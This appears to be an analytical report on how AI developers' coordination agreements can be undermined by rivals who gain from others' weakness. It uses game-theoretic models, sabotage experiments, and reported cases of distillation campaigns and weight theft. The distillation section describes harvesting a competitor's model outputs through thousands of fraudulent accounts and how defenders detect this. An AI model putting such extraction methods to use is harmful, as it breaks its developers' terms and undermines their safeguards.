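# Can coordination be made robust against those who gain when others are less capable?

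## Defectors who gain when others are less capable

Competitors coordinate by agreeing to build something together or to hold back together. Companies pool research that none of them would pay for alone, states cap their stocks of a weapon, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may agree to slow down so that safety work keeps up with what their systems can do. Often no court or police force enforces the agreement, so it lasts only as long as each member does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Members break agreements for different reasons.

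Suppose three AI companies agree to share their safety research and to delay training any larger model for six months. One company sends no staff to the joint project but still reads the results. It is a free-rider, which avoids its share of the work but wants the project to succeed so that it has results to read. Another company secretly keeps training and gives the project a doctored result that wastes a month of its partners' work. It is a spoiler, a defector who gains when the other parties are less capable and so has reason to weaken them. (Capability means what a party can do with its technology, people and knowledge, as distinct from how safely it does it.) A threat to end the project will worry the free-rider but may offer the spoiler what it wanted.

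### The same game with and without rivalry

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us state the difference exactly. A game consists of the parties, the choices open to each, and each party's payoff for every outcome, which is a number for how good the outcome is for that party. In a simple example, two AI developers each choose between restraint (developing more slowly than they could, so that safety work keeps up) and racing (developing as fast as they can, whether or not safety work keeps up). The payoffs are invented for illustration. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If one races while the other restrains, the racer gets 3 and the restrainer gets 0.

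An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. This game has two equilibria, one where both developers restrain and one where both race. A developer who switched alone would drop from 4 to 3 in the first and from 2 to 0 in the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and would go after the hare only if they doubted that the others would hunt the stag too.

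The prisoner's dilemma is a harsher game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) trace it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND who devised it in 1950, in their own RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both talked. Mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, and trust does not help, because a suspect who is sure of his partner's silence still gains by talking.

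So far each developer has considered only its own payoff. Now suppose each values an outcome at its own payoff minus w times the other's. The rivalry weight w runs from 0, where the other's gains do not matter, to 1, where they count as equal losses. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4w to each developer, while racing against a restrainer is still worth 3, because the restrainer gets 0. Mutual restraint therefore remains an equilibrium only if 4 − 4w is at least 3, which requires w to be at most 1/4. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every w, because 2 − 2w always exceeds the −3w that a lone restrainer gets.

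| w | Both restrain | Racing alone | Both race | Restraining alone | Confidence needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 78% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | no level is enough |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | no level is enough |

The last column gives the lowest probability that a developer must assign to the other's restraint for its own restraint to be the better choice. It equals (2 + w)/(3 − 3w). Even without any rivalry (w = 0), a developer needs to be two-thirds sure of the other, and a modest w of 0.1 raises that to almost four-fifths, so agreements can fail from mistrust well before w reaches 1/4. Above 1/4 the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the other does, though both would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. That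 shared preference weakens as w grows and vanishes at w = 1, where both outcomes have a payoff of 0. One developer's gain is then exactly the other's loss, so no agreement can benefit both.

The threshold of 1/4 depends on the payoffs chosen. In general it is (R − T)/(R − S), where R is the payoff from mutual restraint, T that from racing alone and S that from restraining alone. If racing alone had a payoff of 1 instead of 3, mutual restraint would hold up to w = 3/4. Restraint is fragile in this example because the payoff from racing alone is nearly as high as the payoff from mutual restraint.

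One spoiler is enough to make both developers race. If one developer has w = 0.5 and the other has w = 0, the rivalrous developer races whatever the other does. The other expects this and races too, because its payoff is then 2 rather than 0. Suspicion alone can have the same effect, since a developer with w = 0 will race if it puts the chance that it faces a spoiler above one in three. From outside, its conduct looks the same as a spoiler's.

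A free-rider can also face a prisoner's dilemma. If w is 0 and a lone racer earns 5, racing is again better than restraint whatever the other party does. The two kinds of defector differ in how they value the other party's losses. A developer with w = 0 would sacrifice nothing to damage its partner, while one with w = 0.5 would sacrifice up to half a unit of its own payoff for each unit of damage, whether or not it was racing. Repeated dealings can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma if the parties care enough about the future, but they don't usually have to deter this additional form of defection, in which a party accepts a loss to damage the other.

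### Why a party would mind another's gain

Political scientists have argued over the rivalry weight for decades under the name of relative gains. The debate starts with Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the realist school, which holds that states without a common government must look to their own survival. Waltz wrote that an insecure state that could profit from cooperation must ask "Who will gain more?", because a partner may use the larger share to damage or destroy it. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, used this argument to criticize more hopeful theorists, who had assumed that states care only about their own payoffs. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes the conclusion that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its role if it believes that its partners gain more, even when it would gain a great deal itself.

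Grieco expressed the fear as a formula in which a state takes its own payoff and subtracts k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds it, where k is the state's sensitivity to gaps. Lieshout works through a case in which a state expects 25 units and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the arrangement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state joins. Lieshout objects that by Grieco's own verbal rule the state should have refused, since its partner gains more. The formula seems more believable than the rule because it lets a state trade its own gain against the gap. Grieco's k is also the rivalry weight w on a different scale, with w equal to k/(1 + k). His k of 1/3 corresponds to the threshold of 1/4 in the game above, and Lieshout's 0.7 to a w of about 0.41.

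Grieco's formula and his prose also differ in a way that matters for telling spoilers apart from frightened partners. In the prose, all states are "defensive positionalists", who dread falling behind, while only some are "negative altruists", who enjoy being ahead. The formula, however, adds as much for a lead as it subtracts for an equal lag. If a developer minds only being behind, racing against a restrainer brings it 3 and no bonus, which is less than the 4 of mutual restraint, so mutual restraint stays an equilibrium however strong the fear. The fear does make misplaced trust more harmful. At a sensitivity of 1, such a developer needs to be five-sixths sure that its partner will hold back, against two-thirds for a developer without the fear. Better information about the partner can therefore bring a purely defensive party into an agreement, but not a party that wants the lead for its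 own sake, which races all the more readily when it is certain that the other will hold back.

Grieco's historical evidence comes from friendly states. According to studies he cites, Western Europe's first attempt at monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was getting too much out of it. Norway became more willing to join a Nordic trade arrangement as it grew less worried about its share relative to Sweden's, and Sweden helped by offering to put up most of the money for a development bank. These cases show that governments compared their gains, but not that they feared a stronger neighbour, since people who trust each other completely also haggle over shares. Of the theorists Grieco criticised, Robert Keohane had limited concern about others' gains to contests over things like status, which one party can have only at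 another's expense, and Charles Lipson had limited it to military security.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, shifted the argument from what states want to the constraints they face. In his simple game, a state's concern for relative gains depends on whether an advantage can be turned into force. If the losses from fighting are low enough for a state to use today's lead in a successful attack tomorrow, its partner has to watch the gap. If the losses are too high, the partner can accept the smaller share. Many of the disagreements between the two schools turn out to be special cases of this model. The problem can also arise without ill will. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, had already observed that without a sovereign above them, even states content with the status quo find it hard to get what they want.

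In Powell's account, w changes with circumstances. A weapon that makes a small lead decisive raises w, even between governments that felt no hostility the year before, and a secure means of defence lowers it. This also explains why showing that cooperation is beneficial does not settle much. As Miller (2024) remarks in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a realist can take a textbook game with long-run benefits from cooperation, convert the payoffs into relative ones, and analyse the game again.

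Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but finds that they matter much less when the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. The general threshold reconciles his claim about the underlying game with a stag hunt that collapses at w = 1/4, which seems to contradict it. When racing alone has a low payoff, it takes a great deal of rivalry to make it attractive.

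Concern for relative gains is less of an obstacle to a deal between two parties when they have more competitors. Suppose each party subtracts w times the average gain of its competitors from its own gain, so that at w = 1 it cares only about relative position. In a world of two, a deal that brings each side 1 unit is worth 1 − w to each, which is nothing at w = 1. In a world of five, the same deal between two parties raises the average gain of each one's four competitors by only a quarter of a unit, so it is worth 1 − w/4 to each, or three-quarters at w = 1. Sabotage also becomes less attractive, because harming one of four competitors is worth a quarter as much as harming a sole rival, and the saboteur bears the whole burden while the three bystanders share the benefit. However, a pact that benefits all five equally is again worth only 1 − w to each. Frontier AI also has few major competitors,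 namely two states in most of the strategic writing and a handful of companies. Snidal himself allows that relative gains may shape cooperation where a small number of states dominate.

Some markets give companies a w as high as any general's. Suppose two firms compete for revenue of 100. If a slightly better product earns 55 and the other 45, a blunder that drops the leader to second place is worth 10 to its rival. If the better product earns 90 and the other 10, the same blunder is worth 80, even if neither firm dislikes the other. Markets tend toward the lopsided split when customers gain from using what others use, or when the leader's revenue pays for the computing power that keeps it ahead. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect such network effects to form more around AI whose output customers can trust than around sheer volume of output. A lead could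 also widen if AI systems built more capable successors, which then did the same (recursive self-improvement). Knowing how far the market for AI models has moved toward one winner would tell us a good deal about how many spoilers to expect, but that is a separate question.

### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

A common argument for racing to build AI is that if we hold back, somebody worse will build it anyway. This is the reasoning of a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it fits AI depends on the payoffs, and people who disagree about whether it fits usually assume different payoffs.

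Abraham and colleagues, with the United States and China in mind, model two countries, one of which is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most or all economically or militarily important tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either or both accelerate, each country's payoff falls by c, which represents the expected harm from uncontrolled systems, misuse or war.

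Against a rival at baseline pace, acceleration raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and brings an expected harm of c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual caution becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration, and the countries face a stag-hunt coordination game. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 1/4, again purely for illustration, acceleration is worth 20, so mutual caution is stable only if the expected harm exceeds 20. If the loser's share B rises to 80, that threshold falls to 5. The loser's share therefore matters as much as the danger to whether mutual caution is stable. The gap A − B creates the rivalry without w, since neither country in this model cares how the other fares.

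If one country accelerates, the harm c will fall on both, so the other can improve its odds by accelerating too, without adding to the harm. This follows from the assumption that one racer is enough to bring on the full danger. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among the things that later work might change.

Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. His opening game between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition intensifies the competition. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

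In Abraham and colleagues' model, two cautious countries still get AGI, only more safely. The case for a stag hunt assumes instead that if both sides hold back, nobody builds it. Call that outcome 0. A side that builds alone wins W if it keeps control of its system, but with probability p it loses control and everyone suffers a disaster of size D. Building alone then has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pD. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when that value is no greater than 0, or equivalently when p ≥ W/(W + D). The threshold for p is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

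The harm of losing the race does not appear in that condition, because a side cannot lose while the other holds back. Fear of losing undermines restraint when a side doubts that the other will hold back. With p at 20 per cent and D at nine times W, a side that rates defeat as bad as victory is good should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent confident that the other will. If it rates defeat as five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71 per cent confident. Those who stress how terrible it would be to come second therefore have a sound argument for wanting firm proof of the other side's restraint, but not for thinking that restraint would fail once they had that proof.

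One crux, then, is whether an agreement could stop AGI from arriving or would only change how carefully somebody builds it. Another is how large the danger is and who believes in it. Both sets of payoffs yield a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low and a stag hunt when it is high, so a government that thinks disaster improbable faces a prisoner's dilemma under either. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. Real governments may differ, and if even one of them thinks the danger is low, it will race, and the other does best to race too, though it would gladly have held back. The ratio of D to W is also a matter of judgement. A leader who hopes that advanced AI will cure old age within his own lifetime will set W much higher than a colleague who expects only a richer economy.

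The least noticed question is whether another racer adds danger of its own. Suppose each side's system fails independently with probability p, and either failure causes the disaster. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, holding back is the better choice even against a racer once p exceeds W/D, which is about 11 per cent when disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. The race would then be neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, because restraint would be better whatever the other side did. Racing is the natural reply to racing only assuming that the first system to arrive determines the whole outcome, good or bad. That may be true of a system able to disable all its competitors, but it is harder to believe of AI that spreads gradually through an economy and can fail in many places.

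The models alone don't justify calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma without stating the assumed risk. The stag-hunt interpretation has so far left out the rivalry weight, and a stag hunt can become a prisoner's dilemma when the parties count each other's gains as losses.

### Capability and safety

How much harm the rivalry weight does depends on which of the rival's gains it covers. Abraham and colleagues do not include this weight in their game, but suppose each country values an outcome at its own payoff minus w times its rival's. Mutual caution then holds only if (1 + w)(0.5 − x)(A − B) is no greater than (1 − w)c. Rivalry makes the prize larger, because winning also deprives the rival, and makes the danger smaller, because the part of the harm that falls on the rival counts as a gain. With the numbers used before, the expected harm needed for mutual caution rises from 20 to 60 as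 w goes from 0 to 0.5, and at w = 1 no harm is great enough.

That last result is absurd, because it describes a government that does not mind its own destruction as long as its enemy perishes too. A more realistic spoiler wants its rival to have weaker products, fewer customers or a smaller army, but takes no satisfaction in the rival's losses from a catastrophe that harms both. If w applies only to the prize and not to the shared harm, the condition becomes (1 + w)(0.5 − x)(A − B) ≤ c. The harm needed is then 30 at w = 0.5 and 40 at w = 1. Even the most extreme rivalry only doubles the threshold, so parties who agree on nothing else may still agree on avoiding a shared disaster. Lieshout makes a similar point about alliances: a state will ally with a partner who gains more than it does if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

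A spoiler thus benefits when its rivals are less capable, but not when they are less safe. It gains customers when a competitor's model writes worse code, but it may be among those harmed if the competitor tests the model less thoroughly before release and an accident follows. Catalini and colleagues describe how firms that deploy AI agents nobody has properly checked keep the profits and spread the risk over everyone else. A rational spoiler would like its rivals to be slow and careful, so it has reason to mislead them about how to train a powerful model but not about how to keep one under control.

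In practice, a rival's safety is hard to separate from its capability. Catalini and colleagues also expect the ability to check what AI systems do to become a company's most defensible advantage, because customers will pay for output they can rely on. If they are right, better safety work makes a rival a stronger competitor, and a spoiler has a commercial motive not to share its safety methods. Some parties may also expect to escape most of the shared harm. Abraham and colleagues mention a country that can push the risks of uncontrolled AI onto others. For that country, c is small and a rival's carelessness does little damage.

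Damaging a rival's capability can also endanger the saboteur. Abraham and colleagues note that developers who would prefer to be careful may rush for fear that others will outpace them, and a company that has just lost three months to sabotage has good reason to fear this. Losing staff to poaching and having its computers disabled slow its testing as well as its training, and the saboteur is exposed to the risks of whatever the company then rushes to release.

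## How a defector weakens the other members

A member that wants the others to fall behind can race in secret while they hold back, withhold or corrupt its contributions to shared work, damage a rival's work directly, or take a rival's results. Some of these methods are easy to use and hard to notice, and some are worthwhile only when rivalry is much stronger than the others require. Companies can also lobby for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, and governments can openly threaten sabotage to deter a race, but these actions are public and raise different problems.

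### Racing in secret

A spoiler that secretly keeps training can weaken the other members without attacking them, because they slow themselves down by keeping the agreement. In the earlier two-developer game, the spoiler loses 1 unit by racing alone and its partner loses 4, so racing alone benefits the spoiler once the rivalry weight w exceeds 1/4.

A spoiler that trains a model during the pause has to pay for computing power and staff and hide both. Secrecy also delays the reward. If the company releases a model much stronger than its earlier ones, the other members will ask when it trained the model, so it may have to use the model only internally, such as for writing code for the next training run, until the agreement lapses. The company's engineers are the first to know about the training, and its suppliers of chips, electricity and rented computing power may notice that a supposedly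 idle company is buying as much as ever. The other members cannot see those orders unless the agreement gives them access.

### Spoiling shared work

Suppose the members have agreed to report safety findings and accidents to one another. A company that discovers why a widely used training method produces unreliable models can fix its own models and say nothing. It loses almost nothing by doing this, and its silence looks the same as having nothing to report. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, cites a press account of Microsoft employees who were ranked against one another in reviews and withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead.

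A spoiler can do more damage by corrupting its contribution, but this is riskier for it. A false alarm suits a spoiler especially well, because the spoiler wants to slow its rivals rather than make them unsafe. If it reports a hazard that does not exist, its partners may spend weeks looking for the problem. However, partners who cannot reproduce the result will ask who supplied it, and the report stays on file. The spoiler's best defence is to say it made a mistake, since honest researchers make them too.

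Silence about accidents is weak evidence of bad intent, because an honest report gives rivals something to use against the company. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention the soup maker Progresso, which advertised that 95 of its rival Campbell's soups contained the additive MSG. Campbell's American soup sales fell by 4 to 5 per cent. An AI company that tells its competitors about an accident could lose customers in a similar way, so even a company that means no harm may keep quiet.

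Experts regard the lack of trusted channels as a serious gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers to rank measures for protecting AI systems. Sharing incident reports and threat intelligence ranked second in importance, behind a government policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that could profit from the recommendations.

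### Damaging a rival directly

A defector can damage a rival directly without breaking anything. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe how John H. Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen in the 1890s who did not have to sell his machines. Instead, they followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuaded customers to cancel the orders they had just placed. An AI company could hire away a rival's key researchers, which is usually lawful. It could also break the law by tampering with the rival's training data or disabling its computers.

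The defector pays for the sabotage and for concealing it, and risks prosecution or retaliation. The victim is the most likely to notice, since its own work has stopped or gone wrong. But training runs also fail because of ordinary faults, and engineers may search for a bug for some time before they suspect a competitor.

### When spoiling pays

Whether a defector gains by weakening the other members depends on who bears the harm. Suppose each member of an agreement values an outcome at its own payoff minus w times the average payoff of the others. The members share a resource, such as a jointly run computing centre, that is worth v to each of them. A member that destroys it loses v and gains wv from the others' loss, a net change of −v + wv. The member is therefore worse off whenever w is below 1, even if the act has no other downside for it.

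If the spoiler gives up k to destroy a resource worth v that belongs to one rival alone, the others' average payoff falls by v/(n − 1), so the spoiler's position changes by wv/(n − 1) − k. With v = 10 and k = 2, the spoiler gains against a sole rival if w is above 0.2. In a group of six, the change is 2w − 2, which is negative at every w below 1. Konrad (2000) likewise describes sabotage as a "small number" phenomenon in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, which deals with lobbying. Better security also helps, because doubling k to 4 raises the threshold against a sole rival to 0.4.

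The spoiler can get around the protection that sharing offers by corrupting the shared findings and keeping a sound copy for itself. It then avoids the loss of v, while every other member bears it. Their average falls by v, and the spoiler gains wv − k, however large the group is. Withholding a finding works the same way, usually at a smaller k. The table gives the rivalry weight above which each act benefits the spoiler, again with v = 10 and k = 2.

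| Act | 2 members | 3 members | 6 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a resource that all share | never below 1 | never below 1 | never below 1 |
| Destroying one rival's private resource | 0.2 | 0.4 | never below 1 |
| Corrupting shared work but keeping a sound copy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

It is therefore hard for a member to profit from spoiling capability that all members share equally, while a private advantage is an easy target when there are few rivals. But this holds only if the spoiler shares the loss. A member that wrecks the joint computing centre can no longer use it either, whereas one that puts false entries into a pooled archive knows which ones to ignore. Secret racing is closer to the archive case. It leaves every restrained member behind at once, so adding members does not make it less attractive.

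### Sabotage in contests

In a tournament, where pay depends on rank, even people who care only about their own earnings have reason to harm each other. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when a firm bases rewards on how workers compare with one another, narrowing the pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour, so some narrowing is efficient.

A contestant gains from sabotage by becoming more likely to win. Each extra percentage point of probability is worth 1 per cent of the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's, and the contestant will add sabotage until more is no longer worthwhile. Sabotage should therefore increase with the gap, but narrowing the gap also gives people less reason to work. Saboteurs hide what they do, so researchers have little workplace data to test this, and much of the evidence comes from laboratories and sport.

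In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) put 336 students into groups of four for 30 rounds. One student in each group acted as employer and set the total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and the two losers' equal prizes. The other three chose how hard to work and, in most groups, how much to sabotage, and they paid for both. Each unit of sabotage cut the output of each competitor by one unit, and chance also affected the result.

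The students responded to larger prize gaps in the direction Lazear expected, but less strongly than the theory implies. Harbring and Irlenbusch calculated that purely self-interested players would add 0.083 units of sabotage and 0.292 units of effort for each unit of prize gap. The students added 0.041 units of sabotage and 0.110 units of effort. Compared with equal pay, the smallest prize gap raised sabotage by 4.4 units and the largest by 8.2, on a scale from 0 to 50.

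Students in the basic version still chose an average of 5.7 units of sabotage under equal pay, even though it cost them money and could not win them a prize. Some may have been confused or bored, but others may have wanted to do harm for its own sake, which changing the prizes would not fix. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 7.1 when the instructions described a workplace and called the option "sabotage", and to 4.4 when group members could exchange messages. The groups that talked often settled on high, equal pay in return for good work. The benefit of talking disappeared in the final round, when the players had no future dealings to protect.

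*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007; final version 2010) describes an experiment with real work and a subtler kind of sabotage. In sessions of eight, 160 students spent 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. They then counted and graded one another's output. Some students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 bonus for the highest output, as judged by a supervisor. For a third group, the bonus depended on the average assessment of the supervisor and the seven competitors, so students could improve their own chances by marking others down. A postal worker assessed every envelope independently.

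When only the supervisor judged the work, the bonus raised quality-adjusted output by 1.17 envelopes per person, from a base of 11.1. When competitors' assessments also counted, output was 1.49 envelopes lower than without a bonus. Both differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level. Competitors credited one another with about two envelopes fewer than the postal worker did, and they systematically undercounted only the output of people who had produced more than they had. Even when their marks had no effect on pay, students in the tournament undervalued one another's output by almost one envelope, so rivalry seems to have affected their judgement as well as their strategy.

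People in this experiment didn't destroy any envelopes, but they produced fewer and worse ones, apparently because they expected unfair marks. Only 60 per cent of the students in the third version thought that the others would report their output correctly, and the fall in output vanished once Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for this expectation. However, they asked about it only at the end of the session, so some students may have expressed distrust of their rivals to excuse their own poor work. If the expectation of unfair marks did reduce output, an agreement to share research can fail without any sabotage, because a company that expects its partners to belittle or misuse its findings will put less work into them.

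Harbring and Irlenbusch found in earlier experiments that the number of contestants made virtually no difference to behaviour, but this is only weak evidence against the calculation. Carpenter and colleagues point out that sabotage in such experiments almost always hits every competitor at once. The gain from harming all the others, wv − k, does not depend on n, so we can learn little from these experiments about a spoiler that has to choose one victim.

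Saboteurs who can choose their target usually pick the ablest competitor. Chowdhury and Gürtler report this pattern in laboratory contests and judo championships, where fighters commit more fouls against higher-ranked opponents. In experiments, contestants also work less hard early on if a lead would make them a target. The leader in an AI agreement would have a similar reason to hide how far ahead it is. In British horse racing, handicaps that make the contest more even also make riders more likely to obstruct one another. An AI agreement that slows the leader until the others catch up could have the same effect.

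These studies are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. The students in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment earned about 19 euros for two hours of anonymous play and faced no punishment for sabotage. An AI company that sabotaged others could lose its partners and end up in court, but it would also be competing for a far larger prize.

### Taking a rival's results

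Copying increases the taker's own capability, so even a developer with no rivalrous motive (w = 0) has reason to copy a result that is worth more to it than it costs to obtain. A spoiler has a further motive, because its rival may lose customers. Copying is therefore weak evidence that the copier wants to hold anyone back.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions, collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar responses. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service, which requires access to the model but no break-in.

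OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, 2026). In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1 per cent.

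The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which helps explain how such a campaign can escape notice. Anthropic says it looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. It traced the campaigns through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, and some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is more specific than similarity between models' answers, but outsiders cannot check it without the underlying records.

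In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The accusation comes from one side in a contest between states, and no court has tested it. EconoTimes, in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

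*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a further accusation on 30 September, against Moonshot. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which had previously denied developing its models through distillation. In October, anonymous sources also claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but IBTimes UK treats that claim as unverified.

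The accusers have their own interests. Liu notes that Anthropic used its findings to argue for American controls on chip exports. Computer Weekly, in *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, reports that the American developers are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission. Large-scale distillation by Chinese companies still seems likely, because several companies and agencies report it in some detail, but how much it contributed to any particular model is unknown.

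Even if every allegation is true, the conduct looks more like free-riding than spoiling. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities. Anthropic says when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that learns from its rival's models benefits when those models improve, so its interest is the opposite of a spoiler's.

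If followers depend on distillation as heavily as the American agencies claim, a pause by the leading companies would slow them too, because they would have no better models to learn from. That would weaken the argument that a pause would simply let followers overtake. A pause would slow followers less if they could make progress on their own, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many could.

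Distillers pay for access, accounts and services that disguise where requests come from, and defenders can raise that cost. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. It also cites sources who said the Chinese companies had then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. One company's protection can therefore move the problem to another, which gives even fierce competitors a reason to exchange warnings. Warnings do not help much when a distiller buys conversations from third parties, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as harder to stop than direct attacks.

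Stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, is more serious than the alleged distillation, which involves only outputs. A thief who obtains the weights has the whole model at once, can run it without the owner's permission and can try to remove its safeguards. The theft requires a break-in or help from an insider, and because the owner still has its own copy, it may not notice the theft unless it detects the intrusion or the data transfer. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave high priority to protecting weights and other sensitive components while a model runs, and to tamper-resistant hardware for storing the weights. A thief who already has the weights also has less reason than a distiller to avoid damaging the company that made them, because the thief doesn't need that company to stay in business.

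## Retaliation when the parties deal with each other repeatedly

A party that breaks an agreement usually has to go on dealing with the partners it cheated, and they can punish it by withdrawing their own cooperation. This needs no court, but it works less well against a spoiler, because everyone loses when an agreement collapses and a spoiler counts the others' losses as gains.

### How much patience a spoiler needs

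Suppose the two AI developers from the earlier game play it again every quarter, with no fixed end and the same payoffs. Each gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both follow a trigger strategy, in which each shows restraint until it sees the other race, and then races in response. In the harshest version, called the grim trigger, it races in every later round.

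Whether the threat works depends on how much a developer cares about later rounds. Its discount factor, δ, is the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Let R be the payoff from mutual restraint, P that from mutual racing and T that from racing alone. A developer that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which has a present value of R/(1 − δ). A developer that breaks it gets T once and P from then on, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

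δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A developer with rivalry weight w values mutual restraint at 4 − 4w, mutual racing at 2 − 2w and racing alone at 3. The lowest δ that sustains restraint is then (4w − 1)/(1 + 2w). When w is below 1/4, the developer prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, so its partner does not need to threaten retaliation.

| w | Gain from racing alone for one round | Loss in each later round | Lowest sufficient δ |
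|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A spoiler must be more patient to keep an agreement as rivalry increases, because the breach becomes more tempting and the punishment milder. Racing alone takes 4 from the partner, and the spoiler values that loss more as w rises. Mutual racing then takes 2 from each developer per round, but the partner's loss partly offsets the spoiler's own. Even if the spoiler doesn't discount the future, cancelling the gain from one breach takes four rounds of punishment at w = 0.75 and thirteen at w = 0.9. At w = 1, no number of rounds is enough, because the punishment doesn't hurt the spoiler.

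A free-rider is easier to deter. If w is 0 and racing alone earns 5, a δ of one-third is enough, because the free-rider loses the full 2 in every later round.

A moderate spoiler that would break an agreement in a single encounter can have reason to keep it when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. With w = 0.5 and a δ of at least 0.5, the spoiler keeps the agreement, and a partner with w = 0 then has no reason to race either. But the threatened retaliation has to outweigh the spoiler's gain from the most damaging breach available, which may be worse than secret racing. If the same spoiler can also give up 1 unit of its own payoff to do 4 more units of damage, a breach is worth 4 to it instead of 3, and the δ needed to deter it rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

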